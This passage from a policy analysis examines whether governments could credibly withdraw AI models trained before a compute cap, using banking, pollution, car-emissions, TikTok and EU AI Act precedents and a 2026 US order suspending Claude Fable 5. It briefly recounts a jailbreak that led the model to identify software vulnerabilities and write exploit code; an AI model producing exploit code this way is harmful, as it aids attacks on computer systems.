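Banks have a similar reason to take risks together. In *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (Farhi and Tirole, 2012), banks choose how much to rely on short-term debt, which lets them grow but leaves them exposed in a crisis. The central bank can rescue them by cutting interest rates. A cut affects the whole economy, and some of its harms, such as the central bank's loss of credibility, are much the same however many banks need help, so it is worth making only if many do. A cautious bank among reckless ones therefore gives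 up profit for safety that the central bank would have provided anyway. Breaking large banks into small ones doesn't help, because the problem comes from what banks do as a group.

A regulator that abandoned a rollback would also lose credibility whether it spared one model or ten, so it might enforce the rollback against a few developers but abandon it if many had raced. Farhi and Tirole add that when a few banks take risks through ignorance, other banks take more risk too. Developers that would race regardless, perhaps because they doubt the cap will ever pass, could have the same effect. But an AI regulator can withdraw one model and leave another in place, whereas a central bank can't cut interest rates for one bank alone. Racing alongside others therefore protects developers less than taking risks together protects banks.

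*Too many to fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) finds that banks herd even when rescues can be aimed at particular banks. When few banks fail, the survivors can buy them. When many fail, there aren't enough survivors, and the regulator finds it best to rescue some or all of the failed banks. Small banks gain the most from failing alongside others, since nobody would rescue them alone. By the same reasoning, a small AI developer might race only if it expected the large ones to. The comparison is looser for what happens after a bank fails or a model is withdrawn. A surviving bank can take over a failed bank's business, but under a rollback no rival may run the withdrawn model. Rivals can only offer its customers something weaker, so even a single withdrawal causes disruption that a takeover would avoid. Leaving every model in place also requires no public money, while the cost of bank rescues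 gives governments a reason to limit them.

Firms have protected themselves from pollution rules by not preparing to meet them. In *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems*, by Gersbach and Glazer, this hold-up works best when firms hold out together, because a regulator can hardly enforce a standard that no firm is ready to meet. *Self-Financing Environmental Mechanisms*, by Breitscheidel and Gersbach (2005), gives the American Clean Air Act of 1970 as an example. Industry said the Act's emission standards would shut down factories, and in 1977 Congress weakened and postponed them. Breitscheidel and Gersbach's theory assumes that the government can't fine or close a firm for failing to invest, because courts can't verify whether it tried. A training run above the cap is much easier to prove than a lack of effort. Racing also costs money, whereas the polluters saved money by waiting, so a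 developer that wrongly expects others to race too has more to lose.

Karp (2008), in *Correct (and misleading) arguments for using market based pollution control policies*, describes an industry in which either all firms or none may invest in cleaner equipment. Each of many small firms decides whether to buy it, and the regulator later gives every firm the same emissions allowance, which it may not sell. The more firms invest, the cheaper it is for the industry to cut pollution, so the regulator sets a stricter limit, which makes the equipment more valuable. In Karp's numerical example, the regulator allows each firm 0.4 units of emissions if all of them invest and 0.5 if none do, and either outcome can occur when the equipment costs between 0.104 and 0.127. The regulator looks unpredictable to a single firm, but the uncertainty comes from what the other firms will do. AI developers unsure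 about a rollback could be in the same position.

Karp then lets each firm have slightly different private information about costs. This leaves only one outcome, and a firm can find its best choice by treating every possible share of investing firms as equally likely. In the case of racing, suppose the regulator gives in once the share of developers that have raced passes some limit. A developer that thinks every share is equally likely then puts the chance of rollback at that limit. With the earlier figures, the regulator would deter racing only if it were prepared to withdraw the models even after 86 percent of developers had raced. But if D rose steadily from 2 to 6 as more developers raced, the regulator would give in at 25 percent.

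In Karp's model, firms reach the best outcome available under the allowance rule because the later limit on pollution aligns their interests with society's. AI developers' interests remain further from society's, and by the same reasoning they race. The result is at best a rough guide, though, because only a handful of companies can train the largest models, and each can watch the others and may change the regulator's decision by itself.

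### Making a crowded race less attractive

Tradable permits reverse the incentive in Karp's model. As more firms invest in clean equipment, permits become cheaper, so the next firm gains less by investing, and only one outcome is possible. Gersbach and Glazer likewise find that tradable permits can overcome the hold-up where an emissions tax may not. An AI regulator could similarly limit the total use of pre-cap models and make their owners bid for shares of it, so that each developer would have to pay more if more of them raced.

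A regulator could also announce in advance which models it would withdraw first. *Too-Many-To-Fail and the Design of Bailout Regimes* (Wagner and Zeng, 2024) shows that a similar plan can stop banks from herding into the same investments. The government assigns each bank to one of two groups, and each group is meant to hold a different kind of investment. When one kind fails, the government rescues only banks from the group assigned to it, so a bank gains nothing by copying the other group. The government still rescues as many banks as it would have wanted to anyway, so it has no reason to abandon the plan. *Let the Worst One Fail* proposes a tournament in which the government supports the banks that perform best and closes or merges the worst.

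Suppose six developers were considering training models before the cap, and the regulator was willing to withdraw only two. It could promise to withdraw the two that used the most computation. Each developer would then want its run to be smaller than at least two others, so as some reduced their plans, the rest would have to reduce theirs. In principle, this could continue until the runs were no longer worth doing.

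*Uncertainty as Commitment* (Nosal and Ordoñez 2013) finds this kind of competition among banks without any announced ranking. A government that doesn't yet know whether a crisis is general waits to find out, and lets the first banks in trouble fail. No bank wants to be among them, so each tries to take a little less risk than its peers. In the basic version of their model, this works as well as a binding promise never to rescue anyone. Delay would have the opposite effect on a rollback, because a distressed bank runs out of money while the government waits, but a pre-cap model keeps earning money and gaining users.

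Nosal and Ordoñez also find that the competition breaks down when one bank is much larger than the rest. The government has to rescue that bank even if it fails first, so the smaller banks need only be slightly more careful than the large one. A ranking of AI models by training compute could fail in the same way, because the top-ranked model may also have the most users. If the regulator is unwilling to withdraw that model, developers ranked below it face little risk of having theirs withdrawn.

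## How widespread use makes a model harder to withdraw

On the day a company releases a model, a government could withdraw it and leave almost everyone as well off as the day before. Withdrawal becomes more disruptive after that, because more people use the model and each of them relies on it more. If the number of users doubles and the loss to each one also doubles, the total loss quadruples.

### From trial use to dependence

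People trying out a new model still have their old way of doing the work. With regular use, they learn which requests get good results, and they lose practice at the old way. An employer may decide not to replace staff who leave, because the model now does part of their job.

Companies also build software that sends requests to the model automatically, and they adjust the instructions until that model answers reliably. Another model will respond somewhat differently to the same instructions, so changing models means rewriting and retesting them. In the meantime, a company may break contracts that promise its own customers a certain standard of service. Public bodies can take even longer to switch, since they often have to check a replacement's security and buy it through a formal process.

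Once a model is widely used, the people who would lose from a withdrawal are easy to organise. The developer can reach all its users through the product, its investors have money at stake, and firms that sell software built on the model have their own customers to protect.

Dependence doesn't always go this far. Companies can write software that works with several models, and as long as developers compete closely, a customer who loses one model can usually find another nearly as good. But in June 2026 the law firm Steptoe considered reliance on these tools serious enough to warn professional practices that a government order could cut off the AI they used. That had just happened to customers of Anthropic, the developer of Claude.

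### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse, particularly hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. The letter, quoted in News Times (2026), required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model anywhere or transferring it to any "foreign person", even one inside the United States. Anthropic's foreign employees were among those who lost access. According to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable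 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a prompting technique that gets around a model's safeguards. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing. The researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model and that the company had refused. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

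Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. It later reported that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic agrees that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent legal process. But it objects to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a finding like this one, and warns that applying the same standard to every leading developer would essentially halt new releases.

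Many outsiders agreed, including more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders who signed an open letter arguing that the order took the best models away from people defending computer systems. Adam Thierer, quoted in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), thought the administration's priority had become "taking down Anthropic", which it had been fighting with since February. In *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Sobhan (2026) reports that some European lawmakers saw the order as an American "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to have its own AI.

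Not everyone sympathised with the company. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a security researcher who said Anthropic had described its product as a munition until a government believed it. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser who criticised the order, suggested that people worried about existential risk might welcome it for slowing AI development.

The government relaxed the ban in stages. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than a hundred companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 came back worldwide on July 1, nineteen days after the order, but Mythos 5 stayed restricted to organisations the government had approved.

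By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the reported technique. The classifier blocked it in over 99 percent of cases but also stopped harmless coding requests more often. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters describe the letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ended the controls. Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. It also promised to give officials early access to its most advanced models, and computing power to test them. The department kept the right to require a licence again if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

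### Why this withdrawal was easy

The government had Anthropic's newest model switched off in an evening, so developers are wrong to assume that no government would do this to a leading company. S&P Global (2026) reports that the order went out without a review by other agencies. Rozenshtein found its legal basis plausible, but it was uncertain because nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before, and it was far from clear that using a model remotely counted as an export. Anthropic still obeyed at once. It could do so because it and its cloud partners controlled the servers, whereas no order could have recalled openly released weights.

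But Fable 5 had been available for only three days when the ban came. Hardly anyone could have rebuilt their work around it in that time, so Anthropic's "hundreds of millions" can only be the number of people who had access to it. Customers could also go back to Claude Opus 4.8, which the order didn't cover. A rollback under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would almost certainly have removed Opus 4.8 as well, because by the MIRI team's count at least fifty models had already passed that limit a year earlier.

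The government also had a different motive from a regulator enforcing a cap. Officials believed they had found a specific danger, and the disruption was small. In the regulator's game, a threat to withdraw a model under those conditions is credible without any commitment. The June order didn't test the difficult case of a widely used model that has done no visible harm.

Anthropic could also satisfy the government by changing its safeguards. The developer of a pre-cap model has no comparable option, because a new classifier can't reduce the computation used to train it. A rollback would therefore have to last as long as the cap, and there are signs that the government would have disliked even a long suspension. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a prolonged ban could reduce confidence in the American AI industry. InfoQ (2026) quotes Sacks saying that the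 administration wanted Fable 5 back in general release "as soon as possible". He made that conditional on a fix, though, so the government might have kept the model suspended for longer if Anthropic had not produced one.

The settlement could weaken a later rollback threat. The government let Anthropic sell its current model in exchange for promises about future models, which had nothing to do with the Amazon report. This is close to hold-up by the government. Developers that expect a rollback order to end in a similar bargain will still race to train models before the cap if a model is worth more to them than the concessions they would have to make.

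The Atlantic Council's article recommends limits on this kind of bargaining. The government would have to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before suspending a widely used model, and an emergency order would lapse after thirty days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. These rules would protect developers from arbitrary treatment, but they would also rule out withdrawing a pre-cap model that had done no visible harm. A compute cap would therefore need separate legal authority for rollback.

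### Holding models back before release

The ban seems to have made the government's next request easier to enforce. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. By July 8, officials had approved a broad launch. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that OpenAI had surely noticed what happened to Anthropic. It concludes that the government now decides when leading models may come out, although the June 2 executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

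The administration finished its framework for reviewing new models in August but didn't publish it. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis in Lawfare, that outsiders still don't know which models the framework covers or who may see it. A rollback threat has to make clear which training runs would lead to a withdrawal, and developers can't learn that from a secret rule, even if it frightens them.

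One withdrawal apparently made another company more cooperative, which gives some support to Stokey's point that governments can sustain good policy through reputation. But OpenAI gave up less than two weeks of full sales, and its customers lost nothing they already had. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* observes that the Fable 5 order disrupted customers everywhere because it came after deployment.

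Approving a model before release could make a later rollback harder, because the government would have to explain why a model it had examined and approved was no longer acceptable. It could partly avoid this problem by stating from the start that approval would end when the cap took effect.

### Six months to remove Claude from the Pentagon

The American government had more trouble withdrawing Claude from its own offices. In early 2026, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately, but he gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months (Fortune, 2026). The exception gave the most time to the users who depended on Claude the most, since the technology was already embedded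 in military platforms (PBS, 2026).

Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that an official who was otherwise hostile to Anthropic conceded that Claude would be hard to replace quickly, because competing models were "just behind" in specialised government uses. Claude was the first AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks, and Anthropic had signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million the previous summer.

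Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that on March 6 the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. Less than two weeks later, its chief digital and AI officer said the military needed more than a month just to begin moving away from the Anthropic products it was using in operations in Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026).

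Many of the people who had to carry out the order didn't want to. Air Force Times (2026) found Pentagon staff and contractors who considered Claude better than the alternatives. Some were delaying the switch, and others were preparing to go back to Claude once the two sides settled. Parameter describes a chief information officer at one federal agency who planned to delay the change because he expected a deal before the deadline. It also reports, crediting the *New York Times*, that OpenAI was quietly urging the Pentagon to drop its action against Anthropic. Competitors may worry about becoming the next target more than they welcome the removal of a rival's product.

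Users who expect a government to back down from withdrawing a model have little reason to prepare a replacement. Being unprepared gives them leverage over the government, just as putting off investment in compliance does for polluters. A developer's customers could gain this leverage without coordinating, by believing that the model would stay.

The Pentagon nevertheless kept going. The 180 days ran out at the beginning of September, and on September 11 Vincent reported that officials expected to finish moving classified work within weeks (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The delay is modest for such an unpopular order, and lawsuits may have caused part of it.

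The order for all federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic held up less well than the Pentagon's own exclusion of Claude. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a federal judge blocked the wider order on August 27 but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. A month later, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Federal agencies had already been among the first organisations the government allowed to use Mythos 5 by late June, only four months after Trump ordered all of them to stop using Anthropic's technology.

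These events show that a determined organisation can remove an AI system from important work in about seven months. But the Pentagon was acting as a customer. It could give orders to the people who used Claude, and it had other suppliers eager to replace Anthropic. A regulator carrying out a rollback would have to take models away from millions of people and businesses that don't answer to it.

### GPT-4o and the users who wanted it back

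Users can get a withdrawal reversed even when the replacement is better. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, its previous flagship, from ChatGPT. GPT-4o had been available for about fifteen months. Users complained, as *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) describes, and by August 10 the company had promised to bring it back for paying customers.

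Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who admitted that the company had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways". OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after its users had had six months to get to know the newer models.

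| Withdrawal | Time in use | Substitute | Time allowed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | 3 days | Opus 4.8 and rival models | Hours | Fable 5 returned after 19 days, Mythos 5 partly after 14 |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | About 15 months | GPT-5, better in most ways | None once GPT-5 replaced it | Promised back within days, retired six months later |
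| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | More than six months | Rival models, less ready for classified work | 180 days | Classified work due to move by October |

OpenAI's case is weaker evidence about regulators than the other two, since the company had little reason to resist its own paying customers and could restore the model by changing its mind. But it did manage to withdraw the model in February after failing to in August, and the Pentagon also needed months rather than days. Both cases suggest that people give up an established model more readily if they have time to adjust.

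A phase-out allows time to adjust, but it also lets the developer keep earning money from the model. In the earlier example with a residual value of 1, a developer certain of rollback would still race if it could sell its model for more than four months. A 180-day phase-out alone would exceed that. A regulator that wanted both a gentle changeover and a strong deterrent would have to prevent the developer from profiting during the phase-out.

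### When no better model is coming

AI companies often retire models, and their customers usually cope. In return for the trouble of switching, they get a newer model that is usually better or cheaper. In the regulator's game, this means that B, the value of the old model beyond the best permitted alternative, is close to zero or even negative for most users. Ordinary retirements therefore don't show that customers would cope with a rollback.

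Under a cap, the best permitted alternative would probably be weaker than the model it replaced. The switch would be like moving a company from GPT-5 back to GPT-4o, or perhaps further back. If the weaker model couldn't do a task even after the company rewrote its instructions and retested its software, the company would have to hire people to do the task, change its product or stop offering the product.

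A company that retires its own model frees the chips needed to run it and wants its customers to switch to another model, so it has good reason to help them. A developer under a rollback order would instead be losing its best product. It might comply but do little to make switching easy, particularly if it hoped the government would relent.

Pressure to restore an old model normally fades as newer ones overtake it. A cap would keep newer models from overtaking the withdrawn ones, so bringing those back would remain the easiest way to give people better AI. If someone had kept the weights, a government could bring the models back in a day. A regulator would have to refuse to restore them year after year, unless methods permitted under the cap improved enough to make the old models unattractive.

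### Growing too big to ban

So far, dependence has been a by-product of selling something useful, but companies sometimes seek it as protection against the law. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) describes companies whose business plans rest in large part on getting the law changed, including Uber, Airbnb and Tesla. Such companies operate in legal grey areas, try to grow "too big to ban" before regulators act, and then mobilise their users. According to Pollman and Barry's summary for Oxford Law Blogs (2017), the fantasy sports sites DraftKings and FanDuel paid millions to settle investigations while their users helped them win legislation that let them operate.

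In The Regulatory Review's *On Startups and Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2023), Pollman adds that the approach favours well-funded companies with mass appeal whose product can spread quickly. The largest AI developers fit that description well. Unlike Uber, they can grow without risking fines, because training a large model before a cap is lawful. They can also offer the model worldwide on the day of release, while Uber had to recruit drivers city by city.

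A developer that expected a rollback might therefore underprice its model, or give it away, to make withdrawal more disruptive. Suppose the model is worth 30 to the developer if it may keep the model, but only 5 if the regulator withdraws it (4 in early profits and 1 in residual value). Withdrawal then costs the developer 25. Giving up the early profits is worthwhile if the extra users reduce the chance of withdrawal by more than 4/25, or 16 percentage points, for example from 90 percent to 70 percent.

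The plan could fail. More users also means more accidents and misuse, which might persuade the regulator that the model's harm outweighs the disruption of withdrawing it. People who use a free model occasionally may not defend it, especially if a rival offers something similar. By contrast, the users who defended GPT-4o had had fifteen months to become attached to it.

A developer that wants users like those must release its model long before the cap takes effect. A rollback threat could therefore lead developers to race earlier instead of giving up the race, and they might shorten safety testing to do it.

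## Laws that fix a withdrawal date in advance

In the regulator's game, a model stays in use unless the regulator makes a deliberate and unpopular decision to withdraw it. A legislature can reverse this default by passing a law, before developers start racing, that sets the date when running a pre-cap model becomes illegal and the penalty for running one after that. The withdrawal then goes ahead unless somebody acts to stop it.

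Let K be what a government loses, in votes, time and reputation, by stopping the withdrawal. The government now spares the model only if it gains more than K from keeping it. In the example where H is 8, keeping the model is worth 4 more than withdrawing it, so the law holds if K is above 4.

But K is set by the easiest way to avoid the deadline. The legislature can amend the law to move the date. An official may have the power to grant a waiver. A court can block the law or send a decision back to the agency. The executive can also decline to enforce the law, which is very easy if nobody else has the right to sue.

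A developer needs only one of amendment, waiver, court order or non-enforcement to save its model. If each independently had a 5 percent chance of doing so, the chance of a withdrawal on time would be 0.95⁴, or about 81 percent. Developers in the earlier example raced unless they put that chance at 86 percent or more, so they would still race. To deter them, the law would have to keep each route's chance of success below about 3.6 percent.

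Postponement alone can defeat the law's purpose. In the earlier example, even a developer certain to lose its model eventually would race if it expected more than four months of sales.

### The Clean Air Act of 1970

On December 31, 1970, the United States adopted a law that set deadlines for cutting car emissions. From the 1975 model year, new cars had to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburnt fuel) than 1970 models. A similar cut in nitrogen oxides was due a year later. Manufacturers could not sell a car without a certificate from the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and they could be fined up to $10,000 for each illegal sale, more than most cars cost.

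No manufacturer could yet meet these limits. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) calls this approach technology forcing, because the regulator sets a deadline for a result that no technology in wide commercial use can deliver. But Congress let the EPA suspend the 1975 standards for one year if, among other conditions, the companies had tried in good faith to meet them and the technology still wasn't available.

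The big carmakers applied for the suspension in 1972, and the EPA's administrator, William Ruckelshaus, refused. Only one test car had met the limits, and none had done so over the 50,000 miles the law required. The companies sued, and in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, told him to reconsider.

More than a year before the first 1975 cars were due, the federal court wrote that the EPA's authority to shut down the whole industry if the cars failed "would undoubtedly never be exercised", because about one American job in seven depended on cars. Senator Edmund Muskie, the law's main sponsor, had already said publicly that he expected Congress to step in if a shutdown were in sight.

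Before Ruckelshaus decided, an EPA official, George Allen, had argued that the agency could correct a mistaken refusal to suspend the standards by relaxing them later, but probably couldn't reverse an unnecessary suspension. The court replied that a late relaxation would put companies that had prepared at a disadvantage. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors, and the new equipment made cars more expensive and worse to drive. If the EPA relaxed the rules at the last minute to suit the slowest company, Ford would be left with the less attractive cars. A cancelled rollback would similarly hurt AI developers who had believed the threat and trained nothing. Developers who foresee that risk have another reason to race.

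The court thought wrongly refusing a suspension would do more damage than wrongly granting one, partly because the National Academy of Sciences expected a one-year delay to add little pollution. It also thought a narrow escape clause makes it easier to insist on a strict rule the rest of the time.

Ruckelshaus then granted the extra year, with conditions. His decision, printed in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973), set interim limits for the whole country and much tougher ones for California, where about a tenth of new cars were sold. He judged that the California limits would require catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases chemically, on every passenger car shipped there. The extra year therefore also served as a trial of producing converters for a limited share of new cars.

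In a message held by the Ford Presidential Library, President Ford proposed a further delay that would keep the existing standards through the 1981 model year, citing the economy among other reasons. *The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977* (1977), a comment in the Environmental Law Reporter, counts three extensions by the EPA and Congress, which moved the final standards to the 1978 model year.

In 1976 a bill containing another extension died in the Senate after a filibuster that the carmakers themselves supported. Production of the 1978 models was due to start in late summer 1977, and without a new law the carmakers would have to stop their assembly lines. They and the United Auto Workers lobbied Congress intensively, and the two houses agreed on a compromise on August 4, 1977.

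| Pollutant | Limit in the 1970 law (grams per mile) | Limit after the 1977 compromise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 from model year 1975 | 0.41 from 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 from 1975 | 3.4 from 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 from 1976 | 1.0 from 1981, with 0.4 kept only as a research goal |

Breitscheidel and Gersbach use this episode as an example of firms defeating a standard by not preparing for it, and the dates in the table support them. But the cars did change. According to the National Research Council, no new car sold in 1974 had a catalyst, but about 83 percent did in 1975 and all did by 1980. Bresnahan and Yao (1985), in *The Nonpecuniary Costs of Automobile Emissions Standards*, find that the cost of lost performance under the first standards of the 1970s exceeded the costs of the equipment and the extra fuel, but that better technology later reduced it. Jacobsen,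 Sallee and colleagues, in *Regulating Untaxable Externalities*, report that new cars' emissions per mile have fallen by more than 99 percent since 1967.

### Why the carmakers prepared at all

If everyone knew that the government wouldn't close the car industry, the companies' decision to invest is puzzling. *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations* (Kleit 1988) offers an explanation. In its model, a firm can prepare for a standard in advance or comply at the last minute at greater cost. The agency always wants to enforce the standard. The president would rather relax it if the firm hasn't prepared, but may be too weak or too busy to overrule the agency. The firm doesn't know whether the president can do so.

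In Kleit's model, the firm prepares only if it thinks the chance that the president can intervene is low enough. In his numerical examples, that chance can be at most about 55 percent, and the limit falls to 20 percent or less when the government cares little about the future, as it might before an election. He concludes that a government may need to be less "reasonable" to make such rules work. A firm that decides not to comply will also miss the standard by a wide margin, because the president would let the agency enforce it against a firm that only just missed. Similarly, a developer that decided to race would do best to train a very large model and win as many users as it could.

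The odds are worse for a rollback, because developers have more reason to count on relief. A carmaker that wrongly expected relief would have to restrict what it sold, which could cost far more than preparing. In the earlier example, a developer loses only 4 if it wrongly expects relief and gains 25 if it is right.

Firms have another reason to hold back. Yao (1988), in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*, analyses the car standards as a game with a ratchet effect, in which a company that shows it can make cleaner cars makes a stricter standard more likely next time.

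Gerard and Lave's *Implementing technology-forcing policies* (2005) studies how the 1970 law brought in the new emission controls. Their *Experiments in technology forcing* (2007) compares this with a 1969 government mandate for airbags, which did not become compulsory for nearly twenty years. They attribute the difference to politics and regulatory procedure, and reject the idea that airbags were costlier or more complex. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso's *Innovation and Technology Policy* (2007) summarises an earlier version of the argument, which held that the EPA was more credible because it needed an act of Congress to delay its targets, while the safety agency could postpone its own.

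That is slightly too simple, because the EPA could grant a one-year delay by itself and did. Lee and colleagues make a different objection, that Gerard and Lave treat the technology as a black box and overlook how much work carmakers and their suppliers had to do together before it was ready. Two cases are too few to separate the two explanations completely, but the political one fits what happened in 1977. The assembly lines would have stopped if Congress had not acted, so the companies had to accept whatever it could agree on, including firm dates for most of the original cuts.

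The law imposed less on the public than a rollback would, because it covered only new cars and nobody had to give up a car they already owned. The D.C. Circuit worried that drivers who disliked the 1975 models would keep older, dirtier cars for longer. However, carmakers could argue for years about whether compliance was possible, and the EPA had trouble checking. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes an "information vacuum" after a 1969 legal settlement barred the companies from sharing their emissions research. A rollback is simpler in this respect, because an AI developer that still controls the servers can always switch a model off, so it could only argue about the consequences.

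### The law against TikTok

In April 2024, Congress gave the Chinese company ByteDance until January 19, 2025 to sell the American business of its video app TikTok. If it did not, app stores that carried TikTok and companies that hosted it on their servers would face penalties of up to $5,000 for each American user. TikTok then had about 170 million of them, so the theoretical maximum penalty was $850 billion. The president could extend the deadline once, by no more than 90 days, and only after certifying that a sale was well advanced.

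ByteDance didn't sell, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on January 17, 2025. TikTok shut itself off in the United States the following evening, and Apple and Google removed it from their app stores. The service came back about half a day later, after Donald Trump, who was to become president on January 20, promised to protect the companies that kept the app running. On his first day in office, he told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days.

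He postponed enforcement five times, according to The Week's *TikTok finalizes deal creating US version*, without claiming that the conditions for the one permitted extension had been met or asking Congress to change the law. Because the penalties were so large, Apple and Google did not rely on his word on social media, and they kept TikTok out of their stores until mid-February, when they had written assurances from the attorney general.

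The sale closed on January 22, 2026, just over a year late. Search Engine Journal's *TikTok US Deal Closes After Years Of Regulatory Uncertainty* notes that this was the day before the last pause ran out. By then the app had more American users than when Congress acted. SiliconANGLE's *That was a long wait* (2026) cites the new company's figures of 200 million people and 7.5 million businesses.

Oracle, Silver Lake and the Emirati firm MGX each took 15 percent of the new American company. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the 20 percent at which the law would have counted the app as still foreign-controlled. Bloomberg Government's *TikTok Completes Spinoff to Operate in US* (2026) reports that only parts of the American business changed hands and that TikTok's global chief executive got a seat on the new board. Schulze's *TikTok finalizes deal to keep operating in US* (2026) reports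 that the venture promises to protect users' data and secure the algorithm that chooses their videos.

Whether the law failed depends on its purpose. Congress used the threat of a ban to force a change of ownership, and it got one from a company that had refused for years. Even while suspended, the threat had some force, since a later administration might have tried to collect the penalties. But the president had shown within days that he wouldn't let the app disappear, so ByteDance could bargain without much fear of losing everything. The law also forbade continued cooperation with ByteDance over the algorithm, but it let the president judge whether his own deal met that condition.

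The outcome is a discouraging precedent for rollback. Take the developer whose model costs 5 to train and is worth 30 if it can keep it. If a settlement forced it to hand over four-fifths of that value for nothing, it would still have about 6, so racing to train the model would still have been profitable. ByteDance did better than that, because the investors paid for their shares in a deal that The Week values at $14 billion. A new owner at least addresses the worry about Chinese control, but it would not make a model safer if its size is what makes it dangerous.

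### How the European Union treats models already on the market

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the existing law closest to a compute cap with transition rules. It doesn't ban large models, but it places extra duties on general-purpose models whose capabilities pass a certain level, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP belongs in that group. It also lets the European Commission have a general-purpose model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

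The EU AI Act is strict about old products only where it bans a practice outright. Its bans on uses such as social scoring have applied to old and new systems since February 2025. Article 111 exempts most "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. High-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

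Developers of general-purpose models had to comply from August 2, 2025, but Article 111 gives models already on the market by then until August 2, 2027. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, developers of these older models don't have to retrain them, or remove the influence of material they were trained on, where they can't correct something they did in the past. They also don't have to supply information about training data that is missing or disproportionately hard to recover, provided they disclose and justify the gap. Developers therefore have to complete their paperwork as far as possible by the deadline, but have little reason to fear losing an old model over a fault in how it was trained.

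OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, five days too late to qualify for the two-year grace period, which is some evidence that the grace period didn't cause a rush to release models before the cutoff. The company presumably didn't think the exemption was worth hurrying for, which makes sense if the duties were mostly documentation and the model would be out of date well before 2027. Under a compute cap, a developer that launched five days late could lose the whole value of its model.

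The Act's dates proved easy to move. Most high-risk duties were due on August 2, 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed to comply weren't ready. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a delay as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on July 27, six days before the deadline. It moved the duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The Commission's proposal also tied the cut-off for exempting older systems to the new dates. This kind of delay helps companies by postponing the rules and by letting more products onto the market under the old ones.

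### Why a legislature can't lock the date

Moving those dates required the agreement of both the European Parliament and a large majority of national governments. That requirement only prevents a delay when they disagree, and they may all agree to one if a pre-cap model is popular and has done no visible harm.

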